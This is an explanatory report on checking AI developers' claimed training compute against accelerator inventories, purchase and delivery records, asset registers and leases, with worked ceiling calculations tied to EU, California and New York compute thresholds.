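# Checking claimed training compute against accelerator inventories and asset registers

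## Training-compute claims and the hardware records that can test them

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can include fractions. Developers sometimes publish a model's total, and several laws now impose requirements on models whose total exceeds a fixed threshold. Outsiders cannot observe the operations directly, but the chips that perform them are bought, delivered, installed in racks and recorded in company accounts. Someone who knows how many chips a developer had, and for how long, can calculate the most computation it could have done and compare that with the claim.

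Suppose a developer says it trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and a checker has a list of its chips showing 10,000 Nvidia H100s. By Nvidia's specification, an H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common choice for training. In 100 days, 10,000 of them could do about 8.5 × 10^25 operations if they never paused or waited for data. Real runs usually achieve less than half of that. At 40%, the chips would do 3.4 × 10^25 operations, which is only slightly more than the developer claimed, so the claim is plausible. If the list showed only 2,000 chips, they could do at most 1.7 × 10^25 operations in that time, and the claim could not be true as stated. The developer might have used other chips as well, trained for longer, used a lower precision, or got the number wrong.

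Accelerators are chips built for AI computation, such as the H100, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to enforce rules on large training runs, distinguishes these chips from gaming graphics cards by how fast they exchange data with one another. That speed lets thousands of them work on one model for weeks.

The H100's peak rate is 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and about twice that at 8-bit, so a quoted peak rate needs to include the precision. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a training run achieves. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model, up to 16,384 H100s, and utilisation between 38% and 43%. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would need about 68 days, which is a believable length for a training run.

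Most large developers use several kinds of chip, so researchers convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents to add it up. *AI Chip Owners*, the research group Epoch AI's public estimates of who holds the world's AI chips, divides each chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. By this method, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion compares only peak rates, and a chip with immature software may deliver less than its rating suggests. A convenient unit for measuring chip time is the chip-day, which is one accelerator available for one day. An H100 running at its peak rate for a day does about 8.5 × 10^19 16-bit operations.

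### Where claims appear, and what the law attaches to them

Training-compute claims are easiest to find in model papers, when the papers include them. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted training compute, and such omissions have since become common. In securities filings, a listed company reports its capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings, and sometimes its commitments to buy more. It very rarely gives a FLOP total for a named model.

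Filings with regulators carry more weight, especially in the European Union. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not justify it. The developer is supposed to estimate the total before a large run begins, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. It then has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it meets the threshold or expects to. The Commission considers this feasible because large runs require developers to allocate computing resources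 in advance (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). A developer that allocated chips in advance probably has a document identifying them, which would help a checker.

The EU rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated by its research service in October 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

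California set its threshold ten times higher. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy from an archive of AI legislation, counts both integer and floating-point operations. It also includes the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the legal total can cover work spread over many months and several sites.

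New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definition almost word for word. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026. The statute page, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date, so in late 2026 the act does not yet bind anyone. Illinois has also adopted the 10^26 threshold, and a federal draft would do the same, according to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the number. Grok 3 was the first model to pass it, in February 2025, and Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

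Neither California nor New York expressly requires a developer to state its training compute. California's mandatory transparency report includes release date, languages, intended uses and summaries of risk assessments. New York's disclosure statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, though the office that receives it may ask for more. The compute claim in these states is therefore often implicit, because a developer that files nothing is in effect claiming that it stayed at or below 10^26.

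Hardware records can sometimes confirm a silent claim of that kind. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, and 10^26 takes about 29,000. A developer whose whole fleet (everything it owns or rents) is 1,000 H100s could do about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year at full utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, or about twice that in 8-bit, so it cannot have crossed California's line in that year. A developer with 100,000 H100s could cross the line in a month at 40% utilisation, but its chip inventory would not show whether it did.

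The thresholds give developers a reason to understate their training compute, and hardware records are weakest at detecting understatement. The records put a ceiling on the compute a developer could have used, so they can refute a claim that is too high. When a claim is too low, they can only show how many chip-days the developer has to account for in other ways, such as serving customers, running experiments or training other models.

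Figures close to a threshold are even harder to check. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, puts Anthropic's Claude 3.7 at just under 10^26 operations and a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars, and takes this as proof of how fast computing was getting cheaper. Those two figures may not fit together. At 40% of the H100's 16-bit rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, so a cost of $50 million would mean roughly 70 cents per chip-hour, when H100s generally rented for about two dollars or more. The same article cites a projection that a run of this size would cost about $155 million in 2024 and would not fall to $31 million until 2029. Cheaper chips, 8-bit training, or a run well under 10^26 operations could explain part of the gap. Records of which chips Anthropic used, and for how long, would narrow the possibilities much faster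 than arguing about prices.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve co-authors, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to disclose evidence about risk while empowering public bodies to check it. The act also directs California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the act's definitions, and to aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also holds that self-reporting does not remove the need for external verification, and calls computing power a promising target for verification because it is physical and measurable.

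### The records

It is easiest to see what each record contributes by following one purchase: 125 servers with eight H100s each, 1,000 chips in all.

The first record is the **purchase order**, which gives the accelerator model, quantity, price and promised delivery date. On its own it proves only that the developer meant to buy, since buyers amend and cancel orders and suppliers ship late.

The **invoice**, the seller's bill, is firmer evidence of the quantity and price, and a matching bank payment makes it hard to fake. But a supplier may bill before shipping, and a single total can cover chips, cabling and years of support.

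A **delivery note** travels with the goods, and someone at the loading dock signs it. It gives a date, an address and often serial numbers. The address may belong to a server assembler or a data-centre landlord, and even chips delivered to the right building can't be used until engineers install them. Epoch AI puts this delay at weeks or months. Dates therefore matter nearly as much as quantities. For 1,000 H100s, a 90-day delay removes 90,000 chip-days, or 7.7 × 10^24 operations at full rate, which is more than three-quarters of the EU threshold.

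The **fixed-asset register** is the company's internal list of long-lived equipment, with the cost, location, in-service date and retirement of each item. Of all the records, it comes closest to showing how many accelerators the company held on a given day. But accountants keep it to track money, so they can enter a whole purchase as a single "GPU cluster" at $37.5 million with no chip count.

A **depreciation schedule** spreads that cost over the equipment's useful life, the number of years the company expects to use it. If the servers cost $300,000 each and the company assumes five years, the charge is $625,000 a month. Depreciation normally starts when equipment is ready for use, so a checker can compare the month of the first charge with the in-service date. The schedule does not show whether the chips were busy. A chip doesn't slow down when its book value reaches zero, so a checker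 who drops fully depreciated chips from the count will set the ceiling too low.

Engineers keep the **serial-number list** more often than accountants do. It identifies each unit, so a checker can match units to the manufacturer's shipping records and the labels in the racks, and spot a chip listed at two sites.

A **lease** covers hardware that the developer uses but does not own. A good lease states the quantity, site and dates. A cloud contract may specify only a level of spending or capacity, not particular chips. Both kinds of record matter because, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the computing power they use.

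A developer can falsify its own asset register without anyone's help. Invoices, delivery notes and leases are harder to falsify because the seller, carrier or landlord also has a copy. A false version would escape detection only if that party colluded or the checker never contacted it.

### Who does the checking

An outside researcher sees almost none of this paperwork and has to work from public accounts. Epoch AI, for example, starts with the revenue that chip makers report, estimates how many chips that represents, and divides them among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It then runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and publishes the median and the 5th-to-95th percentile range. It assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and it advises against using its figures for financial analysis of a company's assets.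 Estimates like these can distinguish a developer with ten thousand chips from one with a hundred thousand, but they will rarely show whether a claim is off by a third.

An auditor with access to the internal books can do much better, by tracing a payment to an invoice and the invoice to a line in the register. But that access is hard to get. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that such audits need some access and trust, and the law does little to provide either. California has created a voluntary class of government-credentialed auditors, and from 2029 it will keep a mandatory registry of people who audit AI, but *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that neither measure requires a developer to submit to an audit.

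An inspector can enter the building, count the machines and read the serial numbers. Shavit's proposal extends this role furthest. It assumes that a developer will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant, which is also a sensible assumption when reading company records. Each chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory, so that an inspector could later establish what the chip had been training. Many chips already in use lack the security features this requires. Without such snapshots, an inspector can establish that a chip exists, where it is and the most computation it could have done, but not what it did. Even Shavit's scheme depends on a complete list of chips, because a developer could otherwise buy some in secret and leave them off.

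The work runs in roughly the same order whoever does the checking. The checker first calculates the most that a given number of chips could have computed in the claimed period, and a claim far above that maximum fails at this step. The checker then establishes how many chips the developer owns. An auditor traces chips from order to delivery and reads the asset register, an inspector counts machines on the floor, and a researcher without access estimates the total from published accounts. The checker adds chips the developer rented from others, subtracts those it rented out, and looks for unrecorded hardware. The resulting total gives the capacity of the whole fleet, which is usually far more than any single training run used, so the checker deducts the chip-days that went to other work. Finally, the checker compares the claim with the result and decides whether the difference is normal or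 needs an explanation from the developer.

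## Calculating the most a stock of chips could have computed

The sum in the 10,000-chip example works for any mix of hardware. For each type of chip, the checker multiplies four numbers, then adds up the results:

C ≤ Σ (chips of type i × peak FLOP/s of type i × utilisation × seconds in service)

C is the training compute, and Σ means a sum over all chip types. Setting utilisation to 100% gives the theoretical ceiling, which no real run reaches. A realistic utilisation gives the working ceiling, which is probably closer to the compute actually used but depends on a guess about how efficiently the developer ran its chips.

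The European Commission (2025) gives developers nearly the same formula in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A developer can estimate its training compute as C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak rate and U the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes partway through, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. In one example, a language model took 370,000 H100-hours to train. At 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, the Commission gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

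Developers may also estimate the number of operations from the model's design, by multiplying the number of parameters (the numbers the model learns) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text, and then by about six. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, and expects developers to document their assumptions. Its guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement, according to the Commission's explanatory page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

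The Commission's formula can use an equals sign because a developer knows which chips worked on the model, but a checker with an inventory usually doesn't. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of the company's first open-weight model, gives a small example. Reflection's main training job uses 64 of the 72 chips in each rack, and the others serve as spares and do less important work. The first phase of training used 6,144 chips, which implies 96 racks with 6,912 installed chips, and an asset register would show the larger number.

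### Which peak rate to use

Chip makers publish several peak rates for the same chip, and using the wrong one can double the calculated maximum. Nvidia's headline figures often assume 2:4 sparsity, a technique that sets half of a model's parameters to zero in a fixed pattern so that the chip can skip them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, counts only operations on nonzero parameters. Under that rule, the checker should use the lower "dense" rate, because the headline figure includes multiplications the chip skips.

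The H100's headline 16-bit figure is 1,979 trillion operations a second, twice its dense 16-bit rate. The same number is also its dense 8-bit rate, so a checker who finds it in a developer's spreadsheet can't tell whether it is right without knowing the precision. Figures for whole racks need the same care. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) takes the specification of a 72-chip rack of Nvidia GB200s, divides by 72 and halves the result to get 2.5 × 10^15 dense 16-bit operations a second for each chip.

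Researchers also call mixture-of-experts models "sparse" because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. That kind of sparsity doesn't justify the higher rate, since the chip still does ordinary dense multiplication on the sub-networks in use.

The ceiling also depends on the exact version of the chip. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026) lists 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second for the B300 chip in Nvidia's GB300 racks, and 2.25 × 10^15 for the SXM version. Reflection trained on GB300s but uses the lower number, which it attributes to a "Max-Q" version. If an inventory lists only "B300", that ambiguity alone makes the ceiling uncertain by about 11%.

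Precision makes a much bigger difference, because going from 16-bit to 8-bit doubles the theoretical ceiling. The Commission counts all operations equally regardless of precision, so an 8-bit run can legitimately report twice the compute of a 16-bit run on the same chips over the same period. A checker who doesn't know which precision the developer used has to calculate the ceiling from the fastest floating-point format the chip supports. Similarly, for chips that handle several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate of the smallest format and accepting an overestimate.

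The H100's fastest format is 8-bit. Newer Nvidia chips also support 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster still, and researchers have begun to train models in it. The checker should confirm that an "8-bit" rate refers to floating-point numbers, because the B300 performs only 167 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers, a thirtieth of its 8-bit floating-point rate.

Using H100-equivalents can lead to a related mistake. For chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses the 16-bit rate in the conversion instead. Multiplying an H100-equivalent total by 989 trillion to get a 16-bit ceiling therefore counts only half of what those chips can do. Calculating the ceiling from a list of chips by type avoids the problem.

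### Realistic utilisation

A utilisation figure only makes sense alongside the peak rate it refers to. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) reached 858 trillion useful operations a second on each B300 when testing a 1.2-trillion-parameter model with 8-bit arithmetic. That is 38% of the SXM version's 16-bit peak, or 19% of its 8-bit peak. A checker who multiplies the 8-bit peak by 38% will calculate twice the work the chips did. *Format-Aware Fusion* measures even its 4-bit runs against the 16-bit peak, so its percentages could in principle exceed 100.

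Erben and colleagues put the normal range of utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%, and the Llama 3 run was near the middle. Many newer models use mixture-of-experts designs, which tend to have lower utilisation because the chips spend more time exchanging data. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, cites one case in which utilisation dropped from 32.5% to 27.9%, and others in which it could fall below 10%.

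Chips also slow down when they near their power limit. When Tao and colleagues ran very large matrix multiplications on B300s, the median clock speed fell from 1,174 to 960 megahertz, and throughput fell by 15%.

Reflection's figures for Beam are detailed enough to test the whole formula. Pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from a large body of text, took 21.9 days on 6,144 chips. At 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second per chip, the theoretical ceiling was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Utilisation was 21% when training ran smoothly but averaged 18%, because the system needed time to return to full speed after each restart. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went to training steps that were kept. Failures forced 103 recoveries, some of which lost completed work, and the company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days.

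Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14% of the theoretical ceiling, or 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The design-based method gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, from 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens. The two estimates are not independent, because Reflection uses the same six-operations rule to calculate utilisation. Their agreement mostly confirms that the chip count, the dates and the downtime are consistent with one another.

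A checker who applied 40% to the same inventory would have got 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three times the real figure and just above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Part of the problem is that published utilisation figures often leave out downtime. The formula multiplies by every second in service, so its utilisation figure has to account for time when the chips did no useful work. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that frequent chip failures reduced the Llama 3 run's utilisation by only about 1%. Beam's pretraining lost 23% of its time, although the final stretch, after fixes, lost only about 8%.

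Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting scores for the results, makes a single utilisation percentage even harder to defend. For Beam, this phase used about 10,500 chips for roughly four weeks. Its theoretical ceiling at 16-bit was about 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice that of pretraining. Around 80% of those resources went on running the model to generate attempts, and Reflection doesn't report the utilisation. Beam's total would exceed 10^25 FLOP if utilisation in this phase averaged just 12% and the Commission counts the generated attempts, as its broad definition suggests. The chip inventory is compatible with a total above or below that figure.

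For H100s running 16-bit pretraining, 40% utilization is a sensible default, but it would be a poor one for Beam. A checker who wants to show that a claim is impossible should use at least 60%, and preferably 100%.

### How long the chips were in service

Suppose a developer has 60,000 H100s in service for all 90 days of a training run, and another 40,000 for the last 45. The first group provides 5.4 million chip-days and the second 1.8 million, for a total of 7.2 million. At 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, that is about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Multiplying the closing count of 100,000 chips by 90 days would give 3.1 × 10^26, which is 25% too high.

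| Method | Chip-days | Theoretical ceiling, 16-bit | Theoretical ceiling, 8-bit | Working ceiling, 40% of 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group from its own start date | 7.2 million | 6.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Closing count for 90 days | 9.0 million | 7.7 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Opening count for 90 days | 5.4 million | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.2 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 |

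Using the opening count is the more dangerous mistake because it can make a true claim look false. A developer that did 2.3 × 10^26 operations would appear to have exceeded its working ceiling by a quarter. Using the closing count errs in the developer's favour, so it is tolerable as a first pass if the checker has no dates.

These errors are about as large as the uncertainty over utilisation. Using the correct dates but the Commission's 50% instead of 40% also gives 3.1 × 10^26. The dates are easier to settle, because a company can look up when it switched on a group of servers, while its average utilisation depends on logs and on what it chose to measure. Each week of error in the start date of the 40,000 later chips changes the working ceiling by nearly the full EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

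The checker should count chips from the day they became available for work, which can be weeks or months after delivery. If the records leave that date unclear, the checker should use the earliest plausible one, since a later date could make the ceiling too low. Chips that became available after the run began also belong in the sum. Epoch AI believes that developers can add new chips mid-run with some engineering effort.

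When a developer gives no dates for the run, the checker has to assume a length. Erben and colleagues say that large runs usually take two to four months and probably won't ever last more than a year. Epoch AI found that training time for 38 leading language models released after 2020 had grown about 1.4-fold a year. It also argues that beyond a certain length, runs make little economic sense, because the developer would do better to start later with better chips and algorithms. Its central estimate of that limit is 8.6 months, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2, and on the current trend the longest runs would reach it around 2027.

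The nine-month limit describes what a sensible developer would do, but a longer run is physically possible. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a critique of Epoch AI's model, found that past runs were consistent with all but the shortest of the model's limits, but that the data did not support its underlying assumptions. A checker trying to prove that a training run could not have happened should allow a full year. Even a year may be too short for a legal total, because California also counts the operations used in fine-tuning, which can continue long after the original run.

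### What the ceiling can refute

Suppose the developer with 7.2 million chip-days claims 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Those chips could have computed at most 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, even in 8-bit and with perfect software. Even if the developer has overestimated by the Commission's full 30% margin, the true figure would be 1.4 × 10^27, which is still more than the chips could have done, so either the claim is false or the hardware list is incomplete.

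A mismatch can have an innocent explanation. The developer may have used extra chips or a longer run, or the claim may include work done on other companies' hardware. When a developer builds on an existing model, the Commission wants the claim to include the compute that went into the original. A start-up with 500 H100s could do at most 7.7 × 10^24 operations in 90 days at 8-bit precision, but if it fine-tunes someone else's 5 × 10^25 FLOP model, it should report more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission also counts the compute used to generate non-public training data, including discarded samples, and some of that may have run on the servers of a company that sells access to its model. The checker should find out what the claim covers before calling it false.

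A claim of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP would fall between the working ceiling and the theoretical one. To reach it, the developer would have needed 57% of the 16-bit peak, which would be unusually good, or 28% of the 8-bit peak, which would be quite ordinary. The first thing to request is therefore evidence of the precision used, followed by a record of utilisation over the whole run. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages, because something breaks about every half an hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips and the individual logs would be unwieldy.

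Now suppose the same developer claims 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under California's threshold. At 40% utilisation, the claimed run would account for 2.6 million of the 7.2 million chip-days. The other 4.6 million might have been used to serve customers or run experiments, but they would also be enough for another 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP of training. If the developer had used them to train the same model, the true total would be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the inventory would look the same.

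The developer could also say that the run used every chip, but inefficiently. Spread over all 7.2 million chip-days, 9 × 10^25 FLOP means a utilisation of about 15%. Beam's pretraining had a utilisation of about 14% including downtime, so a checker can ask for proof of such low efficiency but can't dismiss the claim.

The ceiling is useful for detecting exaggerated claims because its assumptions favour the developer. It treats every chip as available for the run, and its theoretical form also assumes that none is ever idle. These assumptions make under-reporting harder to detect, because a claim can fall well below the ceiling and still be plausible. Erben and colleagues list under-reporting as one of the two main compliance problems for regulators, and note that estimates of the compute available to a cloud customer "merely provide an upper bound" on the size of its training run.

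They propose comparing a developer's hardware-based estimate with its design-based one, and treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so some tolerance is necessary, but tenfold is very generous. A developer whose hardware estimate was 9 × 10^25 could submit a design-based figure of just under 10^25 without being flagged.

The ceiling can rule out under-reporting when the whole fleet is too small to reach the threshold, as with the developer that had only 1,000 H100s. If a developer has no access to other chips, the cut-off for California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is about 1,600 H100s, which would fall just short even if they ran at full 8-bit speed for a year. The cut-off for the EU's threshold is 160. At a more realistic 40% of the 16-bit peak, reaching California's threshold in a year would take about 8,000 H100s,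 and reaching the EU's would take 800. A fleet of 5,000 therefore probably stayed below 10^26 FLOP, but the inventory can't prove it.

This argument has to cover the whole fleet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider ruling out data centres that have too few chips for a large run, but warn that distributed training weakens the idea. Several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train one model together.

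For bigger fleets, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets someone verify the entries, and then shows that the chip-hours not accounted for are too few for a violation. This could clear a developer when the ceiling alone cannot, but it requires far more access than an inventory does. It also fails if the developer has unlisted chips. To address this, Shavit proposes that the countries that make the chips monitor the supply chain.

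## Tracing chips from order to delivery

The compute formula requires the number of chips, and the most direct evidence for it is the purchase paperwork. Suppose the developer in our example orders its 125 servers, with 1,000 H100s in total, from a server builder in Taiwan for a data centre in Texas. The purchase order comes first, and its number should reappear on the later documents so that a checker can match them. The builder sends an invoice and hands the servers to a carrier, which issues an air waybill if they go by air or a bill of lading if they go by sea. Either one names the sender and recipient and describes the contents. It usually also gives the weight, which a checker can compare with the expected weight of the servers. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 125 of them should weigh at least 16 tonnes.

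Importers file a customs entry declaring the type, quantity and value of the goods, and exporters make similar declarations. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), American exporters file shipment details electronically before the goods leave, and several government agencies can see the filings but don't publish them. Researchers can get trade data from some other countries. The investigative nonprofit C4ADS used trade records to find a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers with restricted Nvidia chips from Taiwan, and that also shipped similar hardware itself. If the builder and the data centre are in the same country, the sale between them produces no customs entry, so a missing one isn't suspicious.

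Finally, warehouse staff count what arrived and write a receiving report. This is the best evidence in the trail that the developer got its chips. But the developer's own employees may have written it, so the checker should compare it with the carrier's delivery record.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final facility, since following every chip would take too much work. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents or hide behind obscure corporate structures. On its own, it would probably only catch actors of low to moderate sophistication. They are writing about smuggling, which relies on deception, whereas an auditor checking an ordinary developer's books will probably find more disorganized records than fraud.

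### Who sells to whom

Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from server builders such as Dell, Lenovo and Super Micro, or from resellers, which typically get their stock from a few large distributors. A chip that passes through a distributor and a reseller can appear on three or four invoices, and only the last invoice shows the final owner.

A supplier's list of direct customers is a poor guide to who has the chips, because intermediaries are common. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, direct customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $27 billion of Nvidia's $96 billion in revenue. Nvidia (2026) warns that the end customer and the shipping destination may be somewhere other than the direct customer's headquarters. In its previous annual report, as Epoch AI notes, the company estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end customers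 in the United States and Europe.

Even the last invoice for a set of chips may not name the company that uses them. At the first site of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, in Abilene, Texas, Oracle buys the chips and rents the computing power to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega-facility*. The investment firm Blue Owl and the start-up Crusoe own the building. A checker who searched OpenAI's purchase records would not find these chips, and the delivery address would be a building that neither OpenAI nor Oracle owns.

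### Matching the order, the invoice and the receipt

Before paying a supplier, a careful accounts department does a three-way match, checking that the purchase order, the invoice and the receiving report agree on the items and quantities. If all three show 125 eight-chip servers, the checker can count 1,000 chips as delivered from the date they were received, but not yet as working.

If an order has no invoice or receipt, the buyer may have cancelled it. Epoch AI cites reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of racks with Nvidia's Blackwell chips by January 2025, and that customers cancelled or delayed some of these orders because the racks overheated. At $46,000 a chip, $10 billion buys more than 200,000 chips. Counting chips from the order alone could therefore include many that never arrived, or that arrived months later as a different model.

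If there is an invoice but no receipt, the shipment may be late, or the supplier may have billed in advance. The carrier's tracking data should show which. If the invoice is for 125 servers and the receipt is for 100, the supplier probably delivered only part of the order, and the checker should look for a second receipt or a credit note for the other 25. Unless a second receipt turns up, the count is the 800 chips in the 100 servers received.

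A shipment that went to an unexpected address needs more attention. The simplest explanation is that another company is installing the servers in racks before sending them on, but the buyer may also have resold them. Epoch AI mentions an allegation that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's research on smuggling into China, the chips allegedly diverted or missing by the end of 2025 added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In such cases the order, invoice and first receipt could all agree, because the chips left afterwards.

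A checker can easily count the same servers twice by accident. A supplier may issue one invoice for a deposit and another for the balance, each describing the same 125 servers. A checker who collects documents from several companies may also count a reseller's purchase and its sale to the developer as two batches. The checker can avoid both errors by comparing serial numbers. Without them, the checker can at least group the invoices by order number and make sure that the total billed doesn't exceed the price of the order.

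### Turning money into chips

When the only available figure is the total price, an analyst can estimate the number of chips by subtracting whatever the payment covers besides servers, then dividing by the price per chip. The price per chip has to match what the buyer bought, because a chip in a finished server costs more than a bare one. In one breakdown, an H100 server's price was about 38% above the combined price of its eight chips.

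The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's revenue per chip alongside reported prices for complete systems.

| Chip | Nvidia's revenue per chip | Price per chip in a complete server or rack |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 2022–23 | $10,000–15,000 | $25,000 (2020 list price) |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | about $34,000 (H100) |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $24,000–35,000 (H100) |
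| H20, a weaker chip for China, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | no figure |
| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | $36,000–49,000 |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | $42,000–55,000 |

For a developer's invoice, the right-hand column is usually the one to use. The left-hand column is for dividing up Nvidia's revenue.

Suppose the checker has only the $37.5 million register entry for a "GPU cluster" and knows that it consists of H100s bought in 2025. At $35,000 each, that is about 1,070 chips. But the payment may also cover the switches and cables that connect the servers. Networking makes up 15% to 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and subtracting 20% leaves about 860 chips. If the buyer instead got the $24,000 price that the largest cloud companies reportedly pay, and the whole sum went on servers, it has about 1,560 chips. The true number in this example is 1,000, so the checker can infer little more than the order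 of magnitude from the price.

Compute is even harder to estimate from spending when the chip generation is unknown. The same $37.5 million that would buy 1,070 H100s would buy about 800 GB200s at $46,000 each, with nearly twice the combined peak 16-bit performance.

Volume discounts matter less. Epoch AI cites an estimate that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, pay 5% to 10% less for Nvidia servers than smaller cloud companies do. The market's average price already includes their discount, so dividing a hyperscaler's spending by that average undercounts its chips by a factor of (1 − hd)/(1 − d), where d is the discount and h is the hyperscalers' share of the market. If h is 50%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06.

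A checker who wants an upper bound should use the lowest plausible price and subtract nothing for networking unless an itemised invoice supports it.

### The $40 billion order for Abilene

In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on roughly 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for Abilene, or about $100,000 per chip. Epoch AI finds the two numbers inconsistent, because GB200 racks typically cost less than $50,000 per GPU, including networking. On that basis, 400,000 GPUs should cost about $20 billion.

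The discrepancy may come from the word "chip", which could mean a GPU or a GB200 module. Each GB200 combines two B200 GPUs with an ordinary processor, as SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025) explains. If Oracle ordered 400,000 modules, it would get 800,000 GPUs. Techzine's *Oracle invests $40 billion in Nvidia GB200 superchips for OpenAI* describes the order this way. With 36 modules to a rack, Oracle would need about 11,000 racks, which at $3.5 million each would cost $38.5 billion, close to the reported $40 billion. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* also puts the completed site at 800,000 accelerators.

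The site's planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts is too small for 800,000 GPUs, though. Epoch AI estimates that each B200 in these racks needs about 2,080 watts, including its share of the servers and other computing equipment. At that rate, 800,000 GPUs would need nearly 1.7 gigawatts before any cooling, while 400,000 would need about 0.83 gigawatts, leaving ample power for cooling.

Other evidence favours the smaller number. Epoch AI cites a report that Google had ordered 400,000 GB200s for about $15 billion, or $37,500 each. That is a normal price for a GPU but far too low for a module, which HSBC analysts priced at $60,000 to $70,000. So people who write about "GB200s" sometimes mean GPUs. The smaller number also fits better with Oracle's total capital expenditure, which was only about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025.

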